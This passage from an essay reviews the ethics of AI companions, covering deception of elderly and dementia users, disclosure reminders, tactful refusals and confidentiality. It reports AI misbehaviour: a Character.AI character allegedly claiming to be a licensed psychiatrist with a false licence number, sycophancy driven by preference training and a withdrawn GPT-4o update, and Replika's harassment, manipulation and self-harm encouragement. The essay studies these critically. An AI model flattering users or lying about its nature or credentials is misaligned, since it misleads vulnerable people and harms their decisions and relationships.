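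Ethicists also disagree about which false impressions count as deception. As Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) report, Sorell and Draper consider a robot deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal, while Johnson and Verdicchio hold that a robot's apparent suffering is deceptive. Anna's greeting would be deceptive even on Sorell and Draper's narrow view if the man believed she was a person.

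### Sparrow's robot dogs

The best-known argument against companions on these grounds is about feelings. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) is about AIBO, a robot dog that Sony's promotional material described as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

The philosopher Sparrow concludes that anyone who benefits significantly from owning a robot dog must be mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal. Some benefits of real pets have little to do with their minds, such as getting an owner out of the house and giving her something to talk about with the neighbours. But he thinks the more important benefits come from the relationship itself. A dog can share a walk with its owner because it experiences the walk too, and she feels needed because the dog really does need her. A robot dog experiences nothing and only imitates a creature that does.

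He adds that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. An owner who lets herself believe that the robot loves her neglects this duty out of sentimentality. The robot's designers and sellers act unethically insofar as they rely on or encourage her delusion.

Sparrow suspected that most of the 90,000 or so people who had bought an AIBO thought of it as a clever gadget, and he saw no delusion in the hobbyists who reprogrammed theirs. But he objected to the plan to give such robots to lonely old people as companions, which he considered a perverse response to loneliness that society had largely caused. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extends this objection to the use of robots in aged care generally, and calls it unethical to try to substitute robots for genuine social interaction.

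One complaint here is that companion robots deceive residents, and the other is that they replace human contact. If a care home cancels visits because its residents now have robots, even a resident who knows exactly what her robot is has lost her visitors. The complaint about deception depends on Sparrow's claim that residents benefit from the robots only if they are deluded about them, and his critics have focused mainly on that claim.

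### Granny and the robots

Amanda and Noel Sharkey share much of Sparrow's unease. *Granny and the robots* lists deception and infantilisation among six concerns about robots in eldercare. The Sharkeys also doubt some of the evidence that robot pets help, because the studies often compare a robot with nothing. They say that someone in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot, but would benefit far more from friendly company.

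Even so, they think Sparrow oversimplifies, because some benefits of robot pets don't depend on anyone being wrong about them. In one study they cite, care home residents talked to one another more when they had Paro, the robot seal, and a taciturn 75-year-old woman became cheerful and talkative. In another, an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got an AIBO. Sparrow himself accepts that a robot pet could plausibly help its owner by giving people something to talk about.

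The Sharkeys also suggest that an owner may willingly take part in the illusion. People at the theatre cry at a death scene even though they know the actor isn't dying. An old woman might similarly enjoy acting as if her robot understood her while knowing that it's a machine. If so, she has no false belief to correct.

### Wilks's reply

Wilks and Jasiewicz, who built a companion for a brain-injured veteran, were responding to a dilemma in an earlier chapter by the Sharkeys. The Sharkeys argue that someone who thinks all deceit is wrong must reject care robots altogether, while someone who would accept a little untruth for an old person's benefit must still ask whether it erodes society's moral standards.

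Wilks and Jasiewicz reply that deceit is "no essential part" of using such companions, so there is nothing to weigh. Companies already phone people with voices that may be recorded or human. Most people can't tell and don't care, and Wilks and Jasiewicz see no reason to think that robot carers will be different. They also deny that anybody has a duty to see the world accurately, since novelists and toymakers don't follow one. In their view, assuming that old people differ from everyone else in this respect infantilises them.

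The comparison with phone calls works for some companions but not for others. The news that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday is equally useful whoever gives it, but "I've missed you" is worth hearing only if somebody has missed the user. The comparison with novelists is also weaker than it looks, because readers know they are reading a novel, whereas Sony told its customers that AIBO's emotions were real.

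Wilks and Jasiewicz are right that a companion doesn't have to deceive anyone. A provider can sell one that is good company and never claims to be human or to have feelings. Their argument shows that honest companions are possible, but not that the ones people can buy are honest.

### Does it matter what is inside?

Sparrow, the Sharkeys and Wilks all assume that it would be false to say a companion cares. Prescott and Robillard question this. They take a relational view, on which being social depends less on what a human or a robot essentially is than on the patterns and consequences of their interaction. On this view, a robot can be authentically social without understanding itself, so its friendly manner isn't automatically a pretence.

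Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, she is entitled to treat the care as genuine, whatever is going on inside it. This sets quite a demanding standard for what a robot can say about itself. A robot that says it cares a great deal and then ignores its owner falls short. To meet the standard, it would have to recognise her, probably remember their earlier meetings, and anticipate some of what she needs. Prescott and Robillard thought in 2022 that few if any social robots could do this, so most robots that said "I care about you" would raise expectations they couldn't meet.

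Prescott and Robillard reject one form of deception outright, which is concealing what the machine can do. Their example is a robot that closes its eyes while a hidden camera stays on. If the robot's only cameras were behind its eyelids, closing them would accurately signal that it can't see. They also say a robot should answer honestly if someone asks about its internal processes, but they don't think it has to keep revealing that it is a machine.

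Judging care by behaviour has an obvious difficulty. Suppose a man marries a rich widow for her money and treats her with perfect tenderness until she dies. Most people would say that he deceived her, even though nothing she saw him do revealed his motive. A behaviourist can reply that he would have behaved differently if she had lost her fortune, and that such dispositions count too. This reply seems right, and it applies to companions. If a companion sends a "thinking of you" message because a timer has registered three days of silence, or because the provider wants lapsed customers back, the disposition behind the message doesn't match it. The provider has concealed something about the machine that matters to the user, much like the camera behind the closed eyes.

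### A user who knows and a user who forgets

A retired teacher may know that her companion is a language model, and roughly how it works, and still feel cared for when it asks about her knee every evening.

Sparrow could say that the teacher is unconsciously deluded, but if neither her sincere statements nor her behaviour can count against this diagnosis, it is hard to see what could. A more careful version of the worry is that she may be deceiving herself, a possibility Kaczmarek raises about emotional relationships with AI in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?* One way to tell would be to look at what she does. If she only enjoys the question about her knee, she is in much the same position as someone enjoying a film. If she cuts short a visit from her sister so as not to keep the companion waiting, she is acting on a belief she would deny having.

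A companion's wording can make a user more or less likely to imagine that it has feelings. "How's the knee today?" doesn't require her to believe anything about the companion, but "I was worried about you all afternoon" encourages her to imagine somebody worrying. So Wilks and the Sharkeys seem right that she needn't be deceived, but only if her companion is careful about what it claims.

A man with dementia might hear from his daughter every morning that his companion is a machine, and by lunchtime think it is an old colleague. The Sharkeys' idea of willing suspension of disbelief doesn't apply to him, because he can't reliably keep in mind that the companion is a machine. Wilks and Jasiewicz admit that their own reply assumes a patient who can grasp the difference between a machine and a person. The charge of infantilising the old is also less persuasive in his case, since he does differ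 from other users in the relevant way.

Sparrow's duty to see the world accurately can hardly apply to someone who has lost the ability to do so. But Sparrow's complaint against manufacturers becomes stronger, because they would be profiting from a mistake that the man can't correct. Prescott and Robillard ask for special care with such users, including consent procedures that involve family and carers. They also cite evidence that emotional processing is better preserved than cognitive processing in people with Alzheimer's disease. The man may therefore still respond to a warm voice when he can't follow an explanation. This is a good reason to give him a warm companion, but it doesn't justify one that claims to be his colleague.

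Dreiman, writing for Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in 2021, discusses what a companion should do when the truth would hurt. Sam, who is 85 and has dementia, asks his AI assistant when his mother is coming to visit. She died decades ago, and reminding him has made him angry and depressed before. Dreiman thinks the assistant should try to avoid the question or change the subject, and may deceive him only as a last resort. It would be wrong to deceive Sally, who is also 85 but mentally sharp, and who asks the same question as a joke. Deceiving anyone about a major matter such as surgery is wrong, however confused they are.

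Dreiman's scheme lets a companion deceive only someone with low cognitive ability, only when the answer makes little difference to the person's care, and even then only rarely. This works well for Sam's mother but less well for questions about the companion itself. A false answer to "Are you my colleague?" can affect how the man takes everything he hears afterwards, even though the question seems minor. If he believes the companion is his colleague, he may trust its advice about his tablets or tell it things he would never tell a machine.

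Carers sometimes create such beliefs with good intentions. *Granny and the robots* describes a smart home for a man with dementia that played a recording of his daughter's voice when he approached the front door at night, encouraging him to go back to bed. The Sharkeys present the home as a model of careful customisation, and he slept better after moving in, but he may also have thought that his daughter was there. Unlike an invented colleague, though, his daughter was a real person who did want him to go back to bed.

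### What people say they would accept

In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), Berridge, Zhou and colleagues asked people to imagine having dementia and to say how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was a real human. They surveyed volunteers from a research panel at a health university in Oregon in June 2020, and analysed answers from 825 adults aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64.

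| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 8.8% |

Among respondents aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable with the idea, compared with about 64% of younger respondents. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than those who weren't. A history of memory problems made no clear difference. In the comments, one person called artificial companions "dishonest - and creepy", and 16 expected that if they had dementia, they would have no opinion or wouldn't care.

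These 16 point to the survey's main weakness, which is that none of the respondents was living with dementia, and people may be poor judges of what they would want in a state they have never been in. Still, people regularly make decisions about future care without that experience, and a person who says now that she doesn't want to be fooled later has given her family a reason not to fool her. The sample was also about 95% white and unusually well educated. The survey covered only deception about whether the companion was human, so it doesn't show how many of the same people would object to a companion they knew was a machine if it said it loved them.

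A smaller study, *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020), seems to point the other way. It surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition about technology and intimacy who had just handled Paro and three cheaper robot animals. Their average age was 28, and most had older relatives. When asked an open question about ethical concerns, 40 said they had none, and only four (6%) mentioned deception. More than half said they would buy one of the robots for an older relative.

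The visitors then rated seven possible problems from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern). Deception scored 3.44 on average. The worry that poorer people couldn't afford the robots scored highest, at 4.72. Bradwell and colleagues conclude that ethicists' concerns differ from those of the relatives who might buy a robot, and that deception is unlikely to be a major barrier to its use.

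This conclusion needs some care because Bradwell and colleagues compared the visitors' views with published philosophy and didn't survey any philosophers. They also treated 3.5 as the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, when the midpoint is 4. The most common score for deception was 4, which suggests moderate concern rather than indifference. A worry that doesn't occur to people in front of a robot cat may still matter to them once somebody mentions it.

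The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. Bradwell and colleagues asked young people about robot animals meant for someone else, whereas Berridge and colleagues asked mostly older people about having an artificial companion that passes as human. People may well accept a comforting illusion more easily for a relative than for themselves. If so, a provider that asks only the relatives who pay will hear too few concerns about deception.

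### Does telling people change anything?

Some authors propose reminding users, occasionally or even continuously, that a social robot is a machine. Some laws on companion chatbots now require disclosures or reminders. These messages can correct the belief that a companion is human, but there is reason to doubt that they reduce attachment much.

*Granny and the robots* cites a study by Sherry Turkle and colleagues (2006) of children who met Cog and Kismet, two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even after the researchers spent some time showing the children how the robots worked and stressing the machinery underneath, the children still saw them as "sort of alive" and capable of being friends. In other research that the Sharkeys describe, children thought a live dog was more likely than an AIBO to have mental states, but most still interacted with the AIBO as if it were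 a real dog. Adults can behave the same way. Bradwell and colleagues mention a study in which people treated Paro as a live pet, and some felt it had agency even though they knew it was a robot.

This finding could encourage providers, because if people can enjoy a companion just as much after learning how it works, nobody needs to mislead them for their own good. But it also suggests that a notice may not protect users. A woman can read every day that her companion is an AI, believe it, and still feel guilty about leaving it alone.

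These studies involved robots that could hardly hold a conversation, and most of the evidence comes from children. An adult who has confided in a language model for a year might respond differently, and a single explanation isn't the same as a reminder every few hours. A trial could randomly assign new users of the same companion to see one disclosure, regular reminders, or reminders only when they seem confused about what they are talking to. It would have to measure beliefs, attachment and wellbeing separately, because a reminder could easily change one and not the others.

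It should also look for harm. For the retired teacher, a reminder is probably a minor irritation. For someone who has just told the companion about a bereavement, "Remember, I'm only an AI" might feel like a rebuff. The man with dementia might learn anew each time that his old colleague isn't there, much as Sam would learn again that his mother is dead. Prescott and Robillard also warn that removing the emotional side of a helpful technology could make people less willing to use it. These harms don't justify lying to anyone who asks, but they suggest that the timing of a reminder matters and that a provider shouldn't assume more reminders are always better.

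### The psychiatrist with a licence number

A disclosure does even less to counter false claims about qualifications, as a lawsuit in Pennsylvania illustrates. On 1 May 2026, the state and its medical licensing board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, a platform where users create characters that they and others can talk to. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, the complaint concerns a user-created character called Emilie that allegedly offered to carry out psychiatric assessments and claimed to have attended medical school and practised psychiatry for seven years. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it allegedly said yes and gave a false licence number. The character had more than 45,000 user interactions by mid-April, according to the complaint.

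Pennsylvania argues that the chatbot violated the state's Medical Practice Act by presenting itself as a medical professional. The state has asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the platform's chatbots from acting as medical professionals. Mondaq's account, from late May 2026 or later, reports no ruling, so these remain allegations.

In its defence, the company says that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. It also argues that a user who has been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument has some force, because a fictional psychiatrist has to be able to say that she is a psychiatrist, and the person who created Emilie presumably knew that she had no medical training.

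The company says its disclaimers make sure users understand that they aren't talking to a real person. A user could accept this completely and still think that the service had the state's approval to assess patients. The question about the licence also looks like an attempt to step outside the fiction and check whether the licence was real. An actor can play a doctor without misleading anyone. But if a man in the audience collapses and his wife asks the actor whether he is really a doctor, he has to stop acting, and a disclaimer on the ticket wouldn't excuse him for giving her a licence number.

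Legislators have noticed the same gap. On 26 May 2026, the New York Senate passed a bill that would prevent chatbot operators from disclaiming liability under it by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill then awaited action in the Assembly.

A provider could let Emilie remain a psychiatrist in stories and still have her answer truthfully when somebody sincerely asks about her licence. Sincerity is hard to recognise, because a user enjoying a hospital drama might ask the same question in character. But if the companion wrongly stays in character, a user who is ill may put off seeing a real psychiatrist, which is much worse than spoiling a scene for someone who was only playing.

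## Agreeing, questioning and interrupting in ordinary conversation

Most of what companions say is ordinary, such as a reminder, a follow-up question or a word of sympathy. But a companion can treat someone badly in any of these without lying or facing a moral dilemma.

In a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015), Sabine Payr starts from EthEl, the eldercare robot that decides when to remind a patient about medication. Even when EthEl decides correctly, it can phrase the reminder in many ways. Payr thinks the differences matter ethically because people have two needs in every conversation: to keep their autonomy and to be accepted by others. A robot should respect both, although they can conflict.

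She examines conversation on three levels: mechanics (who speaks when, and about what), meaning (what the words convey), and relationship (how the speakers treat each other).

### The rabbit and the bathroom scales

Payr's example of mechanics comes from a study in which people lived for ten days with a Nabaztag, a small rabbit-shaped robot that acted as a fitness coach. It could talk but couldn't understand speech, so people answered it by showing it cards. One morning a woman showed it the card for recording her exercise. The rabbit asked whether it could first tell her the weather and her exercise plan for the day, and she agreed. After hearing the weather, she tried to return to her exercise log, but the rabbit asked whether she would be weighing herself, which it hadn't mentioned before. She said she would never do that and tried again to return to the log.

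In Payr's reading, the woman took the rabbit's request to wait as a promise and felt betrayed. Nobody intended to break a promise. The rabbit was only following its script, but a person who did the same thing would be rude.

Payr discusses meaning using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to be relevant. An early telephone system for booking flights misheard "Duluth", a city in Minnesota, as "Toulouse". The caller didn't notice, and she took each new question as a sign that the system had understood her last answer. She patiently corrected the date of her flight, then learned that there were no flights. The system could have prevented this by checking whether Minnesota has a Toulouse. Payr thinks people are offended by irrelevance because they work hard to make sense of what they hear and expect the speaker to have had them in mind.

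Accurate descriptions of the same thing can also imply different things. In a rape trial that Payr discusses, the defence lawyer described a club as a place where "girls and fellas meet". The accuser replied, "People go there." Both descriptions were true, but the lawyer's suggested that she had gone there to find a man. A companion makes similar choices whenever it sums up someone's day, such as whether to say "You stayed in again" or "You had a quiet day".

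Payr's account of relationship relies on the idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, people want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face). When the rabbit asked one user, "Have you weighed yourself yet today?", the question threatened both, because it was really an instruction and it hinted that she lacked self-discipline. The researchers later made the wording more polite, with "Some people find it useful" and "I hope you don't mind me asking". One participant then gave a neutral answer, but two others were still annoyed.

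So a robot can be rude, at least in the sense that people experience its behavior as rude. This evidence comes from a few exchanges with a very limited machine, and a language model would handle the change of subject much better. But better wording wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the users who objected probably didn't want their fitness coach to mention their weight at all.

### A question that sounds like a yes

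Suppose a man tells his household robot to smash his flatmate's laptop. There are two laptops on the table, so the robot asks, "Do you mean the black one or the silver one?" The question seems relevant only if the answer will make a difference, so anyone listening would conclude that the robot is willing to smash one of them, even though it hasn't agreed to do anything.

In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (2018) and *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams presented people with exchanges in which a robot responded to an immoral command by asking for clarification. After the question, people thought the robot more willing to obey and judged the action itself more permissible. The second study found this in a more realistic setting than the first.

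Jackson and Williams trace the problem to the way engineers build these robots. One component checks requests for ambiguity and asks a question as soon as it finds any, before the moral reasoning component has evaluated the request. A robot that would refuse to smash either laptop may therefore sound willing at first. They also argue that people tend to see robots as moral agents, so a robot that seems untroubled by a request suggests that the request is acceptable.

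Both studies measured judgements about a particular situation, soon after the robot asked its question. They don't show that anyone's moral views changed permanently, or that anyone behaved worse afterwards. But a companion may ask its user thousands of questions a year, so even a small effect would be worth avoiding.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022) addresses this problem by making the robot check every possible meaning of a command before it replies. If smashing either laptop would be wrong, the robot doesn't need to ask which one the man meant. In a further experiment, this approach reduced both people's false impression of the robot and the effect on their judgements.

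Language-model companions don't have the same components, but they can make the same mistake. A companion can ask questions about a bad idea, provided that it doesn't assume the person will act on it. If a woman wants help getting back at her sister, a companion that asks "Should the message come from you or be anonymous?" is assuming that she will take revenge. It can ask "What did she do?" without assuming this.

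### How firmly to say no

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Williams apply Brown and Levinson's politeness theory to how a companion should word a refusal. Any refusal threatens the face of the person who asked, and they argue that the threat should be proportional to how wrong the request was. In their experiment, people found refusals that didn't fit the seriousness of the request too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked the robot less.

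If a man asks his companion to help him cheat at an online quiz, "That would spoil it a bit, wouldn't it?" is probably enough. If he asks for help reading his wife's private messages, an equally gentle reply would suggest that spying on her is a minor matter. A plain "No, I won't help with that, because she hasn't agreed to it" would make him lose more face, which is appropriate because the request is more serious.

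Likeability is an imperfect measure of a good refusal, because someone may dislike a companion for being right. It still matters, since a user who feels insulted may stop listening or find a more obliging chatbot. A refusal should also leave room for any legitimate need behind the request. The man who wants to read his wife's messages may be afraid that she is leaving him, and the companion can talk with him about that. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes something similar for language models, training them to give the most helpful answer that is still safe rather than simply to comply or refuse.

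### Noticing

A companion can fail people by saying nothing, as well as by speaking too readily, as the rabbit did about a woman's weight. For *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues filmed a blind woman, whom they call Laura, looking for a stain on her blanket. She first used ChatGPT's voice mode, with access to her phone's camera, and then called a sighted volunteer through the app Be My Eyes.

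With ChatGPT, Laura did nearly all the work. She moved clothes out of the way, pointed the phone at part of the bed, asked what it could see and held the camera still. ChatGPT told her the area looked clean and she was "good to go". Then she moved the phone and started again. She did this four times without finding the stain.

The volunteer spoke up without waiting for a question. When Laura's hand appeared on the screen, the volunteer told her to feel around, then to wait and back up a little. She had Laura touch the camera and then put her hand on the bed beneath it, so that both knew where the camera was pointing. She then told Laura to move her hand to the right and said "right there" when it reached the stain.

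Rudaz and colleagues explain the difference partly by how voice agents take turns. ChatGPT responded only after Laura had spoken and then fallen silent. It could describe what the camera showed, but the video alone couldn't prompt it to speak. If the stain had come into view while Laura was quiet, ChatGPT wouldn't have mentioned it until she asked again.

The comparison is limited to one woman, one volunteer and one version of one agent, although the researchers chose the two recordings from larger collections. ChatGPT also went first, so the bed may have been tidier by the time the volunteer saw it. Still, any assistant that speaks only when spoken to cannot say "stop, go back a bit" at the right moment.

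Rudaz and colleagues point out that whoever mentions something also decides that it deserves attention, so it isn't obvious that companions should speak up more. An agent that can comment on a stain can also comment on an untidy room or a second glass of wine. This matters particularly for blind users, who have fewer ways to check what the agent tells them. The researchers ask whether an agent should stay silent about its user's surroundings unless there is an imminent threat, such as a fast-approaching car, but don't settle the question.

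Payr notes that silence is a message if the other person gives it a meaning. ChatGPT never asked Laura for a better view, so she could reasonably have assumed that the view was good enough.

Text companions usually get a turn after every message, so they don't need to interrupt, but they may need to change the subject. Suppose a man asks for a soup recipe and mentions, for the third time this week, that he isn't sleeping. A companion that only gives him the recipe misses something a friend would notice, but one that lectures him about insomnia does what the rabbit did. The best reply is probably the recipe, followed by a short question about his sleep that he can easily ignore.

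A companion can notice what matters and still respond badly. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, imagine a robot playing a clapping game with a child. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its screen and invites the child to sit on its warm lap. Each response is kind, but together they make it harder for the child and parent to sort out what happened.

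Users could settle some of these cases in advance. Laura might want to hear about every stain on her clothes and nothing about the state of her kitchen. This wouldn't cover things that nobody thought to list, so the companion would still need some judgement about what is serious enough to mention. (Replies to someone in danger raise further questions of their own.)

### Annabelle and Alexa

Laura had to keep the search going for both sides. Hall, Albert and Peel (2024), in *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa*, found something similar in the home of a woman they call Annabelle, who had had dementia for about 12 years and lived alone with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The researchers recorded her living room for several weeks and analysed about 30 minutes of the video in detail.

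Alexa responds only after it hears its name, so Annabelle would say "Alexa", wait for its light to come on, and then ask it to turn off the lights or set a reminder. She often said "please". Once she thanked it quietly without saying its name, so she can't have been trying to get a reply.

When she was confused or distressed, she usually didn't address Alexa. She walked around saying "not a clue" and "I give up", and described the search for her glasses aloud. Because she hadn't said its name, Alexa wasn't activated. Hall and colleagues infer that she knew the device couldn't help her with these things.

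Annabelle treated Alexa most like a companion when she was cross with it. After it played the wrong songs, she called it "utterly useless" and a stupid woman. Another time she wondered aloud whether she ought to be so rude to "her", and then said that Alexa was only what someone had programmed, and not very well. She seems to have moved easily between treating the device as a person and as a machine.

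Annabelle was therefore supplying both sides of the companionship, including the courtesy, the quarrels and even the worry about whether she had gone too far. This may have done her some good, since while she blamed Alexa she wasn't blaming herself, as she did at other times. But a company that advertised such a device as a companion would be taking credit for what she contributed.

This is a single case, and Hall and colleagues don't claim that Annabelle is typical. The device also did little beyond carrying out commands. A companion built on a language model can ask about the glasses and sympathise when she can't find them, so it visibly contributes more to the conversation. It is less clear whether it would do something more important, which is to tell Annabelle things she doesn't want to hear, as a good companion sometimes would.

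### Why companions agree too much

Language models tend to tell people that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy comes from training a model on what people like, unlike the robot's misleading questions about the laptops.

Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

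P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training can turn people's mild preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, people choose the one that agrees with them 60% of the time, or with odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, training that fully succeeds will multiply the model's original odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that was equally likely to agree or disagree at the start would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier.

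In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed people's comparisons of replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched their views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

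Companions may be especially prone to this because their makers want them to be warm. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained several models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Memory may worsen the problem. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models often agreed more when they had information from a user's earlier conversations.

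### How often, and what it does to people

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures flattery using the same idea of face as Payr. It tested 11 models on requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models protected the user's face about 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties they were right in nearly half the cases.

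Reddit is a harsh standard of comparison because strangers there have no friendship to protect. A user's real friends might also take her side, but they usually know something about the other person in the quarrel. If a companion would have supported either side, its support gives her no information about who was right.

The best evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. They found that models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran experiments with more than 1,500 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to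 repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The participants' approval makes the problem hard to fix through the market. If people reward a chatbot for harming their relationships, the provider will see good ratings and repeat visits and conclude that everything is going well. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people tended to see those chatbots as unbiased.

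These experiments mostly measured attitudes and intentions after brief conversations with general-purpose models, so they don't show how a year of agreement from a companion affects users. The effect could fade as users learn to discount the praise, or grow as they stop consulting anyone who disagrees with them.

In *The Incorporation of Moral-Development Language for Machine-Learning Companion Robots*, Plaisance and Cruz (2019) argue that a companion's replies should use the language of the higher stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In that theory, moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through loyalty to one's group and its rules, towards universal principles such as respect and justice. The language is meant to encourage users to think the same way instead of reinforcing selfish or self-defeating impulses.

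They didn't test this proposal, but it gives a companion something to aim for besides approval. However, Plaisance and Cruz also report that religious people and relatively conservative people tend to score lower on the standard test based on Kohlberg's theory. A companion that steered everyone towards the higher stages might therefore correct those users more than others, and they could fairly object that it was promoting a particular outlook. As a more modest remedy, the companion could ask the user how the quarrel looked to the other person. That question doesn't assume that a particular moral theory is right or that the user was wrong.

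### Six kinds of harmful behaviour

Flattery is only one way for a companion to behave badly. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), Renwen Zhang and colleagues analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika and sorted the companion's harmful behaviour into six categories:

- **Harassment and violence**, including unwanted sexual advances, made up about a third of the harmful cases.
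- **Relational transgression** made up about a quarter. It covers behaviour that would break the norms of a human relationship, such as ignoring the user's feelings, trying to control or manipulate her, or claiming to have been unfaithful.
- **Misinformation** made up a little under a fifth.
- **Verbal abuse**, **encouragement of self-harm** and **privacy violations** made up the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the roles a companion can play, from committing the harm itself to enabling something harmful the user wants to do. Excessive agreement belongs to the enabling role. If a man says he is going to stop speaking to his family and his companion calls this brave, the companion has made his own decision easier for him.

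The proportions don't measure how often companions behave in these ways, because the excerpts came from a Reddit forum where Replika users choose which conversations to share. A shocking or absurd reply makes a much better post than a pleasant chat, so harmful behaviour may be far more common in the collection than in ordinary use. Some harms may instead be underrepresented, because users are unlikely to post something that embarrasses them.

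This selection also distorts the comparison between categories. A user can recognise harassment immediately, but may never discover that information was false or that the company mishandled her data. Flattery is even harder to detect this way, because a man who enjoys hearing that he was right about his brother has no reason to complain. An excerpt may also leave out what came before it, so an insult could be part of a story the user asked for.

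The study is good evidence that all six kinds of behaviour occur, and it gives designers a list of behaviours to test for. Estimating how often they occur would require a random sample of complete conversations. Providers have the records to draw one, but users thought these conversations were private, so researchers should get their consent before reading them.

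## Emergencies and confidences

People confide in companions partly because they expect nobody else to find out, but some of what they confide is dangerous to keep secret. A woman may tell her companion that she has fallen twice this week, or that she no longer wants to live, and ask it not to tell her daughter. If the companion keeps quiet, nobody who could help her will know, but telling someone would break her confidence, and she may never tell it anything important again.

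Doctors and priests face the same conflict, but a companion probably meets it more often than most friends do, because it is available at any hour and users don't have to face it the next day. Popular Science's *DARPA’s Virtual Therapist Is ‘Like Talking To A Dog’* reports that patients preferred talking to a machine. Researchers told some patients that a human was operating Ellie, a virtual interviewer, and told others that she was only a program. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an analysis of 3,200 mental health conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, in which 37% contained a crisis message, such as one about suicide or killing someone. The share among all chatbot conversations must be far lower, but a companion that talks with thousands of lonely people will certainly receive such messages.

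### The veteran who said he wasn't married

Wilks and Jasiewicz built a companion for a brain-injured veteran and called it CALONIS, after a Roman soldier's servant. The veteran had severe memory problems and found it hard to start a conversation or carry out simple tasks. His wife looked after him full time. The researchers wanted him to form some kind of relationship with CALONIS so that it could find out useful things, such as where he was going when he left the building. They also required that his wife find it acceptable and that it not come between the couple.

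In the first trials, a hidden person supplied the machine's words. The veteran responded better to the supposed machine than to a person, giving more answers that went beyond yes or no. His wife said she would have liked to have those conversations with him but never did. During one that she could hear, he said he wasn't married.

Nobody had to decide whether to tell the carer what the patient had said, because she had heard it herself. But Wilks and Jasiewicz expected the two to have separate conversations with CALONIS later, and the companion would then need a rule about what to pass on. Passing on his remark about his marriage would probably have hurt her for no good reason. He would answer any question, even if only at random, so the remark may not have reflected his feelings. If he had said he was going out alone, however, she would have needed to know at once.

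A reasonable rule is to tell the carer only what she needs to know to keep the patient safe. It should also apply to what she confides, since she might tell CALONIS that she is exhausted and sometimes wishes she could leave. The rule fails if the carer is the danger. If a patient says that his wife hits him, CALONIS should not tell her, but someone else needs to know.

Wilks and Jasiewicz doubt that privacy means much to someone with as little memory as the veteran. They say he may not remember anything he would want to keep from others, and may be able to function only if his carers know everything about him. But being unable to keep secrets doesn't seem to remove his claim to privacy. A surgeon shouldn't let onlookers in just because a patient under anaesthetic can't hide anything. The veteran's dependence on his wife is a good reason for her to know a great deal about him. It isn't a reason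 to give the same access to the hospital's visitors, the company that makes the companion or the stranger who was secretly supplying its words.

### What people would let a robot report

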